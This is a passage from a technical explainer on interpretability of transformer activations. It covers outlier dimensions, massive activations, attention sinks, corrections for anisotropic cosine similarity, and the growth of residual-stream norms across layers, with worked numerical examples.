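| Mistral 7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 1.2% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 7.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 1.3% |
| OPT 13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 0.1% |
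| StableLM 2 12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 0.0% |

Removing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%. In the first five models, the outlier dimensions favour common tokens. OLMo 2 predicted "the" for 21,532 of the 50,000 passages when only its 24 outlier dimensions were left.

These dimensions act much like a constant. When Pythia 12B predicts "States", correctly or not, its outlier dimensions still strongly promote "the", but the other coordinates outweigh them. This supports the earlier conjecture that a shared offset in the last layer lets a model favour common words by default. However, Macocco and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which BERT showed the opposite tendency, predicting more frequent tokens after its extreme dimensions were removed.

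The 2021 and 2025 results conflict less than they seem to. Timkey and van Schijndel removed coordinates one at a time from small models, while Macocco and colleagues removed up to 38 together from models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The two groups also chose their coordinates differently. In OPT and Gemma 2, much as in GPT-2 and XLNet, the extreme values hardly affect accuracy. A coordinate's share of the cosine is still a poor guide to its importance, but that doesn't mean outlier dimensions are useless.

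*Embracing Anisotropy* (2026) reports that masking the single most critical coordinate in Qwen3 8B cut performance by 51.3% on average. But the paper ranks coordinates by how much masking them reduces performance, so this result doesn't establish that the same coordinate dominates cosine similarity.

### How massive activations arise

Massive activations are extreme values that appear only at particular tokens, whereas outlier dimensions are extreme for most inputs. Macocco and colleagues describe massive activations as about 1,000 times the mean, usually confined to four or fewer coordinates, and most prominent in the middle layers. They found none in the last layer of the eight models they studied.

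Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how massive activations form in Llama and Qwen models. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every prompt. In the early blocks, this turns almost any first token towards one direction. In all seven models they tested, more than 98% of the vocabulary developed massive activations when placed first. Full stops and line breaks can also develop them later in a text, because some early attention heads make these tokens attend mostly to themselves.

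The MLP in one or two early blocks then amplifies any token whose activation points in this direction. This happens in the second of 32 blocks in Llama 2 7B and the seventh of 36 in Qwen3 8B. The MLP multiplies two functions of its input together, so its output can grow with the square of the alignment. The output goes into a few coordinates in nearly fixed proportions. Later blocks add values hundreds of times smaller to those coordinates, so the spike persists until one or more of the last blocks adds a nearly opposite vector and cancels it.

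In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) also traced the jump to a single layer in Qwen3 4B. They found that the gain of the normalisation before the MLP favours the first token, and that the MLP does most of the amplification.

*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single coordinate of the MLP's input triggers massive activations. In Llama 3.2 1B, this is coordinate 894, which in one example was 8.8 at the first token and between −0.8 and 1.1 at the others. Mao and colleagues also fed the MLP random vectors. Massive activations appeared when they swapped the largest value into coordinate 894, but not when they swapped it into coordinate 0 or 1742. They report such a coordinate in all six models they examined.

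They also dispute an assumption in Sun and colleagues' derivation, that the MLP's non-linear function leaves its input almost unchanged at these tokens. This was roughly true in only one of the six models. Their own derivation also gives quadratic growth when the trigger coordinate is large, so the disagreement is about the mechanism inside the MLP. Both accounts imply that the weights fix the direction of the spike. In Llama 3.2 1B, Mao and colleagues calculate that for a large enough trigger value, the output lies within about 0.3° of a single column of the MLP's output matrix, whatever the token.

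### From massive activations to attention sinks

Normalisation turns tokens with massive activations into nearly identical inputs for the next block. Suppose an activation has 4,096 coordinates, one equal to 1,000 and the rest of size 0.5. Its root mean square is about 15.6, so before the gain is applied, normalisation reduces the large value to about 64 and the others to about 0.03. Without the large value, the others would have been scaled to 1, so the coordinates that carry the information specific to that token end up about 31 times smaller. Two such activations have a cosine similarity of about 0.999 even if their smaller coordinates are unrelated.

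Measurements support this. In Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues found that these tokens point in different directions before the amplifying block, but the cosines between them are close to 1 after it. Shi and colleagues found that the first token in Qwen3 4B keeps nearly the same direction across inputs and later layers, even though the model doesn't add a special token at the start of a text. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) reports that in a Llama model adapted to speech recognition, some later tokens also line up closely with the first token from layer 2 onwards.

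Tokens with massive activations are often attention sinks, which receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) report in *From Attention to Activation* that the first token receives 52% of all attention in GPT-2 Medium. They attribute this to the softmax function, which makes each head's attention weights add up to 1. Even when no token is relevant to a head, the weight must go somewhere, and the first token is the only one that every position can attend to. When they trained a small GPT-2 with an extra 1 in the softmax denominator, so that the weights could add up to less than 1, the first token's share fell from 46% to 4%.

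Massive activations make it easy for a head to use the first token in this way, because a nearly constant input gives a nearly constant key, and the head can learn queries that match it. In the models that Shi and colleagues studied, sinks begin one layer after the massive activations appear. Models that have sinks also seem to depend on them. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* reports that replacing the activation at the first position disrupted attention for the rest of the generated text.

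Attention sinks can exist without massive activations. Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters and added a second normalisation to each block's output. The largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, while their measure of attention sinks hardly changed, from 46.0% to 44.7%. When they replaced normalisation with a bounded function applied to each coordinate separately, the largest activation fell to 153 and the sink measure rose to 61.0%. A strong attention sink therefore does not prove that massive activations distort a model's cosine scores.

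### The first token in an average

In the same model, including the first token can lower the average cosine between random token pairs but raise the cosine between mean-pooled texts almost to 1. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, Timkey and van Schijndel found an average cosine above 0.99 between two tokens in first position and 0.623 between two tokens elsewhere. The average for a mixed sample depends on how often first tokens occur and on their cosine with the other tokens.

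Suppose every text has ten tokens and first-token activations are at right angles to all others. If we sample activations at random, 1% of pairs consist of two first tokens and score about 1. Another 18% contain one first token and score 0, and the remaining 81% average 0.623. The overall average is about 0.51, compared with 0.623 without first tokens. In texts of 128 tokens, first tokens are too rare to matter much, and the average is about 0.61.

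Mean pooling gives the first token far more influence than the others because longer vectors contribute more to an average. The longest activation that Gupta and colleagues measured in Llama 3 8B was about 46 times the average length. If the first-token activations of two 20-token texts are that long and point the same way, the pooled vectors have a cosine of about 0.99, even if every other activation is at right angles to all the rest. This explains why random word pairs scored about 1.000 when activations were pooled over all positions.

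Leaving out the first position avoids this, but any full stops or line breaks that have massive activations remain. The analyst should also state whether the input began with a beginning-of-sequence token, a special token that many models place before the text. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B had massive activations on a short test sentence only when this token was present. In Gemma 3 models they appeared either way, but were much smaller without it.

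### Why are individual coordinates special?

In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) studied a 200-million-parameter model at Anthropic and found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer reached extreme values. They investigated why, since the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary in principle and a strong shared direction would normally spread over many coordinates.

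They measured the effect with kurtosis, which is high when a few values are much more extreme than the rest. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the values' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. A vector in a random direction has an expected kurtosis of about 3. The kurtosis of the model's activations was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation, so the extreme values depended on the model's own axes.

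Tests did not support two possible causes of the extreme values. The first was LayerNorm, whose gain scales each coordinate separately. The extreme values remained when the researchers replaced it with a version that used one scale for all coordinates. The second was the limited precision of computer arithmetic. To test this, they trained a model that rotated its activations whenever a layer wrote to the residual stream and reversed the rotation whenever a layer read from it. This model performed as well as the original. Its kurtosis was about 3 in the stream but still high inside the layers, where the weights were stored in their usual coordinates.

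Elhage, Lasenby and Olah ruled out other explanations and provisionally concluded that the most likely cause was Adam, the standard training algorithm. Adam scales the update to each weight by the recent size of that weight's gradient, so its behaviour depends on the axes in which the model stores its weights.

To test whether scaling updates weight by weight causes outlier dimensions, Kaul and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with different algorithms. Kurtosis was 140 with Adam and 70 with RMSProp, which both scale updates this way, but only about 3 with plain stochastic gradient descent, which does not. Gradient descent also produced the worst model, so the outliers could have been a by-product of better training. To rule that out, they built OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients before applying Adam's scaling. It removed the outliers without making the model worse. *S2D* (2026) cites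 further work in which making Adam's scaling less adaptive reduced outliers.

Training settings also affect massive activations. When Sun and colleagues turned off weight decay, which keeps weights small during training, the largest activation rose from 3,818 to 12,275, and predictions became slightly worse.

Kaul and colleagues regard outlier dimensions as meaningless artefacts of the optimiser, which seems to contradict the finding that these dimensions help predict common words. Both could be partly right, since a model may benefit from a shared direction that favours common tokens while Adam concentrates that direction in a few coordinates. OrthoAdam's success suggests that the model doesn't need this alignment with the axes, but it doesn't show that the shared direction is useless.

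The optimiser explanation accounts for why a few coordinates dominate the cosine, but not why the baseline is high. If the activations were rotated so that the same mean vector was spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates, kurtosis could be close to 3 and every cosine would be unchanged. Deleting the five largest coordinates would then have almost no effect, but subtracting the mean would work equally well in any set of axes.

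## Which corrections make cosine scores comparable?

The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, −1, 0) are only about 11° apart, with a cosine similarity of 99/101, or about 0.98. If (10, 0, 0) is the mean vector and we subtract it from both, we get (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0), which have a cosine of −1. The original score is better for checking whether the next block receives similar inputs, while the mean-subtracted score is better for checking whether the two inputs differ from a typical input in the same way.

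The cosine after centring does not reflect the size of that difference. The vectors (10, 0.001, 0) and (10, −0.001, 0) also have a cosine of −1 after centring, although they were originally about 0.01° apart. It therefore helps to report the lengths of the centred vectors with their cosine.

Researchers mainly use six corrections. In the table, b is the baseline similarity, m is the mean vector and sᵢ is the standard deviation of coordinate i. The vectors u₁, u₂, … are the principal components, and λⱼ is the variance along uⱼ. The analyst measures all of these on a reference sample at the same layer.

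| Correction | What it computes | Can it reorder pairs within a layer? | Does it depend on the choice of axes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the baseline | cos(x, y) − b | No | No |
| Mean-centring | Cosine of x − m and y − m | Yes | No |
| Standardisation | Cosine after replacing each xᵢ with (xᵢ − mᵢ)/sᵢ | Yes | Yes |
| Removing top components | Cosine after centring and deleting the parts along u₁, …, u_k | Yes | No |
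| Whitening | Cosine of the vectors with entries uⱼ·(x − m)/√λⱼ | Yes | No |
| Rank correlation | Correlation between the ranks of the coordinates | Yes | Yes |

### Subtracting a number or a vector

Subtracting the baseline puts the average unrelated pair at 0 in every layer, but it doesn't put the layers on the same scale. The pair in the earlier example scored 0.8 with a baseline of 0.6 and 0.995 with a baseline of 0.99, so subtraction leaves 0.2 and 0.005. To recover 0.5, the cosine of the pair's deviations, in both layers, we also have to divide by the distance between the baseline and 1:

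c ≈ (cos θ − b) / (1 − b)

This formula is unstable when b is close to 1. If we estimate the higher baseline as 0.992 instead of 0.99, the result falls from 0.5 to 0.375, while an equal error in the other layer lowers that layer's result only to 0.497. The formula also assumes that the mean makes up about the same share of every activation, which is false for tokens with massive activations.

Neither version can change the order of pairs within a layer, because each applies a single increasing function to every score in the layer. Mean-centring can reverse the order. Suppose the mean is (10, 0, 0) and we compare (10, 1, 0) with (10, −1, 0) and with (10, 5, 0). The raw cosines are 0.98 and 0.93, so (10, −1, 0) looks closer. After we subtract the mean, the cosines are −1 and 1.

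A baseline correction is therefore enough to test whether paraphrases stand out from random pairs more clearly in layer 10 than in layer 20. But an analyst who suspects that the shared mean distorts which of two sentences is closer to a third needs to correct the vectors themselves.

Mean-centring fails when a few coordinates vary much more than the rest, because subtracting a constant vector leaves every variance unchanged. Suppose one of 768 centred coordinates is 50 for half of the inputs and −50 for the other half, while the others are about 1 in size. Almost every cosine is then close to 0.77 or −0.77, depending only on whether the two inputs have the same sign in that coordinate.

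### Rescaling, removing and ranking

Standardisation gives every coordinate the same variance, which solves this problem only if the excess variance lies along the model's own axes. For example, a centred two-dimensional cloud might have a variance of 100 in one direction and 1 in the perpendicular direction. Standardisation makes the cloud round if these directions are the axes. But if they lie at 45° to the axes, both coordinates have a variance of 50.5, so standardisation divides them by the same number and changes no angle.

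In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) argue against standardisation on the grounds that the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary, and that centring alone is enough to make cosine valid. The architecture does make the axes arbitrary, but in many trained models outlier dimensions line up with them. If Adam causes that alignment, standardisation should help much less in a model trained with an optimiser such as OrthoAdam. Standardisation can also amplify noise, since it gives nearly constant coordinates the same weight as the others.

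Removing the top principal components works in any set of axes. After centring, the analyst deletes the k directions along which the reference sample varies most:

x′ = (x − m) − [u₁·(x − m)] u₁ − … − [u_k·(x − m)] u_k

Mu and Viswanath proposed the method for word vectors in 2018 and suggested removing about one component per hundred dimensions, or seven for a model with 768. The analyst has to choose k, the number of components to remove, and the method fails if those components carry the information under study. For instance, if a corpus mixes code with prose, the first component removed may be the one that separates the two.

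Whitening keeps all the components but rescales each to a variance of 1, so an IsoScore computed on the whitened reference sample would be 1. It also magnifies the directions with the least variance, which may contain mostly noise. If the variances range from 0.01 to 100, whitening stretches the lowest-variance direction 100 times as much as the highest-variance one. The reference sample must contain more activations than there are coordinates, or some variances will be zero. For Llama 3 8B, that means more than 4,096 activations, and many more for stable estimates.

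Rank correlation needs no reference sample. It replaces each coordinate with its rank within its own vector, from 1 for the smallest to d for the largest. With no ties, the score is

ρ = 1 − 6 (D₁² + … + D_d²) / (d (d² − 1))

where Dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of coordinate i. The vectors (100, 1, 2, 3) and (100, 3, 2, 1) have a cosine of 0.9996. Their ranks are (4, 1, 2, 3) and (4, 3, 2, 1), which gives ρ = 0.2. The large coordinate now counts only as the highest rank, but it still raises the score, since the other three coordinates on their own have a rank correlation of −1. With thousands of coordinates, one shared rank matters little. A mean vector spread over many coordinates matters more, because it puts them in a similar order for every input.

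### Tests against human judgements

Timkey and van Schijndel tested four of these corrections against human ratings of word similarity. They took 4,577 word pairs from four standard datasets and averaged each word's vectors over 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences. They then measured how well each model's ranking of the pairs matched the human ranking at every layer of GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet.

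Standardisation did best, improving on plain cosine everywhere except in the early layers of BERT. Mean-centring helped substantially in most models but failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three high-variance coordinates still determined how the scores varied. This contradicts Brzozowski and Chung's view that centring is always enough.

Removing seven components generally helped, but not in the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. In RoBERTa, removing only the first component worked better. In GPT-2, removing components produced no significant improvement, whatever the number. Rank correlation improved the match in every layer of every model, though often by less than standardisation or component removal.

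After correction, the late layers also matched human ratings at least as well as the middle layers did. Earlier studies had found that late layers match human judgements poorly, and some researchers had concluded that these layers lose general information about meaning. The test covers only small, older models, and averaging a word's activations over hundreds of sentences removes most of the effect of context, so the test is weaker evidence about which correction to use for single activations.

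Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared 19 similarity measures on sentence pairs, using 19 models and seven datasets. The models included plain language models and embedding models trained so that cosine reflects meaning. The datasets contain human similarity ratings, paraphrase labels or labels for whether one sentence implies another. Each model's score is the rank correlation between its similarities and these ratings or labels.

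Parupudi divided the models by the share of variance in their most variable coordinate. In the nine models where this share was above 1%, cosine averaged 0.324 and rank correlation improved on it by 0.053. In the other ten, cosine averaged 0.602 and the best alternative on each dataset improved on it by 0.001. The variance share had a linear correlation of 0.95 with the gain from the best alternative, or 0.91 without GPT-2, an extreme case. Baseline similarity had a correlation of 0.69 with that gain.

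| Model | Baseline similarity | Variance in the top coordinate | Gain of the best alternative over cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 41.1% | 0.148 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.572 | 15.0% | 0.067 |
| ELECTRA | 0.907 | 10.1% | 0.060 |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 8.4% | 0.057 |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | 0.415 | 0.5% | 0.004 |
| Paraphrase-MPNet | 0.051 | 0.4% | −0.001 |

Qwen2.5 7B gained more than RoBERTa despite its much lower baseline. E5-large, an embedding model, has a baseline of 0.696 but only 0.2% of its variance in the top coordinate, which puts it in the group where alternatives barely help. A high baseline alone therefore does not mean cosine ranks pairs badly, because the shared part may hardly vary.

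Parupudi removed the top ten principal components to test whether the dominant directions cause the problem. In the first group, average cosine performance rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the alternatives' advantage over cosine shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions reduced it by only 10%. In the second group, removing the top ten components lowered cosine performance by 0.014, so the leading components carried useful information there.

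Cosine improved in all nine models of the first group, including GPT-2, where Timkey and van Schijndel found no significant benefit in the last layer. One study compared sentences and the other compared words averaged over many contexts, so the best number of components may depend on the kind of vector as well as the model. Pooling may also partly explain GPT-2's extreme figures, because its massive first-token activation can dominate an average over tokens.

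Plain correlation between two activations subtracts each vector's own average coordinate, a single number, instead of the mean vector, so it does not replace any of these corrections. In Parupudi's tests, its performance differed from cosine's by at most 0.0002 on any model and dataset. Neither study tested whitening.

### The average cosine of centred vectors

After centring, the average cosine similarity of a set of vectors says almost nothing about what the model has learned. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, gives a short proof. Take K vectors and subtract their own average from each, so that the centred vectors v₁, …, v_K add up to zero. The squared length of their sum is then also zero, and expanding it gives

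0 = ‖v₁ + … + v_K‖² = (sum of all ‖vₖ‖²) + (sum of vⱼ·vₖ over all j ≠ k)

If every centred vector has length r, the first sum is Kr². The second contains K(K − 1) dot products, each equal to r² times a cosine, so it is K(K − 1)r² times the average cosine. Solving for the average gives

average cosine = −1/(K − 1)

If K vectors have equal lengths after centring, their average pairwise cosine is exactly −1/(K−1), even if the vectors are random. No set of K vectors can have a lower average, because the squared length of a sum of unit vectors cannot be negative.

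Abrahao once mistook this identity for a discovery. In image classifiers, training tends to arrange the class averages as a regular simplex, in which every pair has a cosine of −1/(K − 1) for K classes. An earlier version of Abrahao's paper treated an average cosine of about −0.10 among ten categories of tokens in language models as evidence of the same arrangement, since the ideal value is −0.111. Abrahao withdrew that version before review, partly because random groupings of the same data scored as well or better.

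The spread of the individual cosines is more informative than their average. Among the vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), two pairs have a cosine of −1 and four have a cosine of 0, so the average is −1/3. Four vectors pointing to the corners of a regular tetrahedron have the same average, but every pair has a cosine of −1/3.

The same caution applies to a result from Brzozowski and Chung, who grouped activations from layer 6 of Pythia 160M into clusters and compared the cluster averages. Centring reduced the mean cosine between these averages from 0.362 to 0.002, and in an image model from 0.298 to −0.001. The values before centring show that a shared offset had inflated the scores. They also describe the values after centring as consistent with an even spread around the origin, but the identity alone gives −0.0002 for 4,096 clusters, the number in their longest training runs.

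Whitening a small set of activations with its own mean and variances removes the differences between their cosine scores. If K activations span K − 1 directions after centring, as they normally do when K is at most d + 1 in a d-dimensional stream, whitening turns them into the vertices of a regular simplex. For 21 such activations in a 4,096-dimensional stream, every pair would score exactly −0.05, regardless of the texts' content.

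### Comparing models with different baselines

The difference between correcting scores and correcting vectors matters for a claim in Jeong's *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (April 2026). Jeong studied how 12 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters represent 21 emotion categories, using base and instruction-tuned versions from six families. For each emotion, Jeong averaged the last-token activations of several short passages, then subtracted the average over all 21 emotions. This gave each model a table of 210 pairwise cosines. Jeong then correlated these tables to compare the models, a method called representational similarity analysis (RSA).

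Among the instruction-tuned models from five of the families, the tables correlated at 0.74 to 0.92. The table from the base version of Gemma-3 1B correlated at only about 0.17 to 0.25 with that of every other model. This model also had the highest anisotropy, 0.997, which Jeong measured as the average cosine between the raw activations of 20 neutral sentences. The lowest was 0.491, in the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B.

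Jeong first tried to correct for these differences by subtracting a baseline from every entry in a model's table and dividing by the table's standard deviation. The correlations between models did not change. A rank correlation depends only on the order of the entries, which this operation preserves. An ordinary (Pearson) correlation already subtracts each table's average and divides by its standard deviation, so it is also unaffected. Jeong concludes that linear normalisation cannot fix the comparison and recommends reporting the baseline as a warning instead.

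The conclusion applies only to corrections to the table. Correcting the activations before computing the cosines, by standardising the coordinates or removing the top components, could change the order of the 210 pairs. Jeong acknowledges that such corrections might work but did not try them, so the study leaves open whether Gemma-3 1B has a similar emotion geometry that cosine does not reveal.

The baseline in Jeong's warning also describes raw activations, while the tables compare emotion vectors that are already centred. The average cosine between the emotion vectors is close to −0.05 if their lengths are similar, however high the raw baseline is. However, a raw baseline of 0.997 means that an activation's deviation from the mean is only about 5% of its length, which makes the deviation more sensitive to numerical error. Jeong ran the models in 16-bit arithmetic, which rounds each number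 by up to about 0.05%. Rounding an activation once would therefore change its deviation by at most about 1%, too little to explain correlations near 0.2. Errors could still build up during the computation, and Gemma's deeper layers returned undefined values. Jeong notes that a run at higher precision would help settle this.

A few dominant directions are another possible cause. The cosines in the base Gemma's table have a standard deviation of 0.333, compared with 0.097 for the base Mistral 7B. For random vectors, a standard deviation of 0.333 would correspond to only about nine effective directions. (Jeong describes a wide spread as a sign that a model distinguishes emotions well, but also calls Gemma's representation immature.) If a few directions dominate, removing them might bring Gemma's table closer to the others.

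The choice of layer is another problem. Jeong used the layer where the 21 centred vectors had the lowest average cosine, reasoning that the emotions are furthest apart there. But the centring identity implies that any layer where the vectors have equal lengths reaches the minimum of −0.05, even if some emotions nearly coincide, so the criterion largely selects for equal lengths. The choice also affects the reported link between size and anisotropy, because Jeong measured each model's baseline at the layer chosen this way. Models with wider residual streams had lower baselines, with a rank correlation of −0.88 across the 12 models. But the base and instruction-tuned versions of a model are usually very similar, so the 12 models amount to little more than six independent cases.

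### Choosing the reference sample

A centred score depends on the sample used to compute the mean. For the vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, −1, 0), subtracting a mean of (10, 0, 0) gives a cosine of −1, subtracting (9, 0, 0) gives 0, and subtracting (10, −3, 0) gives 1.

The sample's mix of topics can have a similarly large effect. Suppose a reference sample contains only cooking and sport, and that the squared distance between the average activations of the two topics is four times the variance within each topic. We then compare two otherwise unrelated cooking texts. If p is the share of cooking in the sample, the centred activations of both texts contain (1 − p) times the vector from the sport average to the cooking average. Their expected cosine is roughly

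4(1 − p)² / (4(1 − p)² + 1)

After centring, the cosine between two cooking texts is 0.76 if cooking makes up 10% of the sample, 0.50 at 50% and 0.04 at 90%. At 10%, the score is high because both texts are about cooking, which is unusual in that sample. To study differences among cooking texts, an analyst should use a sample of only cooking texts, so that centring removes the shared topic.

Centring at a frequency-weighted mean can make rare categories look alike. Suppose three category averages point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, with a cosine of −0.5 between each pair. If one category supplies 80% of the sample and the others 10% each, the mean lies close to the common category. After centring, the two rare categories have a cosine of 0.32 with each other and −0.81 with the common one. The rare categories score as similar only because both are far from the mean. Abrahao centres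 categories at a frequency-weighted mean and shows that a weighted version of the centring identity still holds, but the plain average cosine is no longer exactly −1/(K − 1).

The size of the sample used for centring matters less than its content. An estimated mean contains some random error, which centring adds to every vector. If the mean comes from n independent activations, two new, unrelated activations have an expected cosine of about 1/(n + 1) after centring, while two from the sample average about −1/(n − 1). These values are roughly 0.05 and −0.05 with 20 activations, and negligible with 1,000. However, tokens from the same text are not independent, so 1,000 tokens from five documents give a much less reliable mean than one token from each of 1,000 documents.

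The reference vectors should also be of the same kind as the vectors under study. Mean-pooled texts vary less than single tokens, so standard deviations from one should not be used to rescale the other. First tokens need particular care because they can distort the mean. If the first token's activation in every 128-token text is 46 times as long as the others, as in the earlier pooling example, it can shift the mean by about 36% of a typical activation's length. Subtracting that mean would give all the other tokens a shared component, which would raise a baseline similarity of zero to about 0.11.

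## How can activations be compared across layers when their length grows?

In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the norm of a typical activation grows by about 4.5% per layer from about layer 5 to layer 41, a nearly fivefold increase in total. Cosine similarity ignores length, but the growth still affects comparisons between layers, because an update of a given length turns a long vector less than a short one.

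In many other models, but not all, the norm also grows by a steady percentage per layer over part of the network. It grows faster than exponentially in the smallest GPT-2 models and falls in some layers of models from EleutherAI, the group that trained Pythia. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) averaged norms over 10 million tokens and found that they generally increase with depth.

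The first token is an exception. Its norm jumps in the early layers, where massive activations form, and then changes irregularly. Since a given first token always produces the same activation, the model can learn exactly which vector will cancel it. The 4.5% figure for GPT-2 XL excludes this position.

### Why does the norm grow?

Csordás and colleagues point out that in an untrained model, every attention and MLP sublayer has the same expected output length, because normalisation gives them all inputs of the same length. If these outputs were at right angles, the residual stream's length after l blocks would be proportional to √l, and block 41 would increase it by only about 1.2%. Steady growth of 4.5% per block requires later outputs to be longer, to point partly in the same direction as the stream, or both.

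In GPT-2 XL, the residual stream grows both because block outputs get longer in later layers and because they point partly along the stream. The weights that determine the size of the attention output grow at roughly the same rate as the output itself. When the MLPs in layers 30 to 43 receive random inputs of fixed length, their outputs also grow at this rate, though this test is less direct because random inputs produce much longer outputs than real activations do. A block's output at right angles to the stream would need to be about 30% as long as the stream to produce 4.5% growth. The real outputs are shorter than that, so they must point partly along the stream.

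It is less clear why training would favour growth. One conjecture is that normalisation makes it hard to delete information. An activation of length 30 that contains 3v and one of length 60 that contains 6v can give the next block the same input, but deleting v requires an output of −3v for the first and −6v for the second. It may be easier to make all new outputs longer, so that old information makes up less of the activation. At 4.5% growth per layer, a component that no block changes falls to about half its original share of the length after 15 layers.

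Weight decay should discourage this strategy by penalising large weights. However, many training programs exempt normalisation-layer gains from the penalty, and larger gains can also lengthen a block's output.

Csordás and colleagues found that the residual stream also grows rapidly in Llama 3.1 models, but that the blocks' outputs grow more slowly than the stream in these models. In the 8B, 70B and 405B versions, the length of each update relative to the stream drops sharply near the middle of the network and rises again only in the last few layers. The relative lengths are steadier in Qwen 3, especially in the 14B model. In Qwen 3 32B the pattern reverses, and early layers contribute less than late ones.

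### Why a larger norm need not mean a stronger concept

Suppose a concept adds a component of length 5 to an activation of length 50 at layer 10, and a component of length 8 to an activation of length 160 at layer 30. The component has grown by 60%, but its share of the activation's length has halved, from 10% to 5%. Each block receives a normalised copy of the stream, so the concept's signal is weaker at the later block, ignoring the effect of the gain. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) similarly argues that a single coordinate can grow very large without much changing what the next block computes.

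An analyst can compare a concept's strength across layers by dividing the activation's component along the concept's direction by the activation's norm. This works badly if a massive activation or a large mean vector dominates the norm. Dividing instead by the component's standard deviation over a sample of texts at the same layer avoids that problem, but it measures something slightly different, which is how unusual the component is at that layer.

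The raw length of an update is also a poor measure of a layer's importance. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) followed the last-token activations of 1,000 Wikipedia passages through Llama 3.1 8B. The length of the update was fairly constant in early layers and increased most in the last third of the model, which they call acceleration. But the cosine between successive activations also increased with depth, so the direction was changing less at each step. A longer update can change the direction less if the activation it is added to has also grown. For example, an orthogonal update of length 3 turns an activation of length 10 by about 17°, while one of length 8 turns an activation of length 50 by about 9°.

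Norms are even harder to compare across different architectures. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) reports norms up to 120 times larger in standard models than in a design built to prevent growth. It argues that growth reduces the influence of later layers and wastes some of their computation. *LayerRoPE* (2026) lists several other remedies, including Layer-Norm Scaling, which multiplies the normalised input of block l by 1/√(l + 1), and Hyper-Connections, which replace the single stream with several parallel ones. A lower norm in such a model is weak evidence of what the model represents.

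### Why neighbouring layers look alike

Let h be the activation before a block and u the update that the block adds. If u is at right angles to h and r = ‖u‖/‖h‖ is its relative length, then h·(h + u) = ‖h‖² and ‖h + u‖ = ‖h‖√(1 + r²). The cosine between the old and new activations is therefore

cos(h, h + u) = 1/√(1 + r²)

If a block adds an orthogonal update one-fifth as long as the stream vector (r = 0.2), the cosine between the stream before and after the update is 0.98. A high cosine between neighbouring layers therefore results from adding short vectors to long ones, even when the block has computed something entirely new.

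Small updates can still add up to a large change in direction. If ten successive updates are each 0.2 times as long as the activation they are added to, and at right angles to everything already in the stream, the cosine between the first and last activations is 1.04⁻⁵, or about 0.82. After 30 such updates, it is about 0.56.

In *Deja Vu*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured these cosines in seven sizes of OPT, a family of decoder-only models. In the largest, with 175 billion parameters, the cosine between consecutive layers was around 0.99 from the second layer onwards. The median was above 0.95 in every model. They also found that the stream was much longer than the updates, which supports the explanation above. If an update is orthogonal to the stream, a cosine of 0.99 means that the update is only 0.14 times as long as the stream.

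These scores are computed from raw activations, so part of the similarity comes from the mean vector, which may change little between layers. In some layers of OPT models, even unrelated tokens have an average cosine similarity of 0.99 or more. A useful control would compare one token's activation at layer l with a different token's activation at layer l + 1. If that score is nearly as high as the same-token score, the same-token score is weak evidence that the model preserves information about a particular token.

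Centring can change the cosine considerably. Suppose the mean accounts for 98% of an activation's squared length, and an update adds an input-specific part that is 10% as long as the activation and at right angles to it. The raw cosine between the old and new activations is 0.995. But the old activation's deviation from the mean is only 14% as long as the activation itself, so the cosine between the old and new deviations is 0.82.

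Lawson and colleagues subtracted the mean vector at each layer before comparing neighbouring layers, mostly in Pythia models. The activations remained fairly similar, and more so in larger models. Centring ensures that the shared mean can't produce this similarity. They describe it as a control for changes in the norm, which cosine already ignores. In Llama 3.1 8B, Fernando and Guitchounts correlated each coordinate's values across texts with its values at the next step, which also removes the coordinate's average. Most coordinates had correlations above 0.8, even in the earliest layers.

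### What each block adds to the stream

A more informative score is the cosine between a block's update and the stream it enters. If c is that cosine, the two equations

‖h + u‖² = ‖h‖² (1 + 2rc + r²)

cos(h, h + u) = (1 + rc)/√(1 + 2rc + r²)

give the new length and the similarity between neighbouring layers. For updates with a relative length of 0.2:

| Update-to-stream cosine, c | Cosine between neighbouring layers | Change in norm |
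|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.982 | −8% |
| 0 | 0.981 | +2% |
| 0.5 | 0.988 | +11% |

Neighbouring layers have almost the same cosine similarity in all three cases, although the first update removes part of the existing vector and the last one strengthens it. An update shortens the stream only if c, its cosine with the stream, is below −r/2, where r is the update's length divided by the stream's length before the update. The stream can therefore keep growing while updates have slightly negative cosines.

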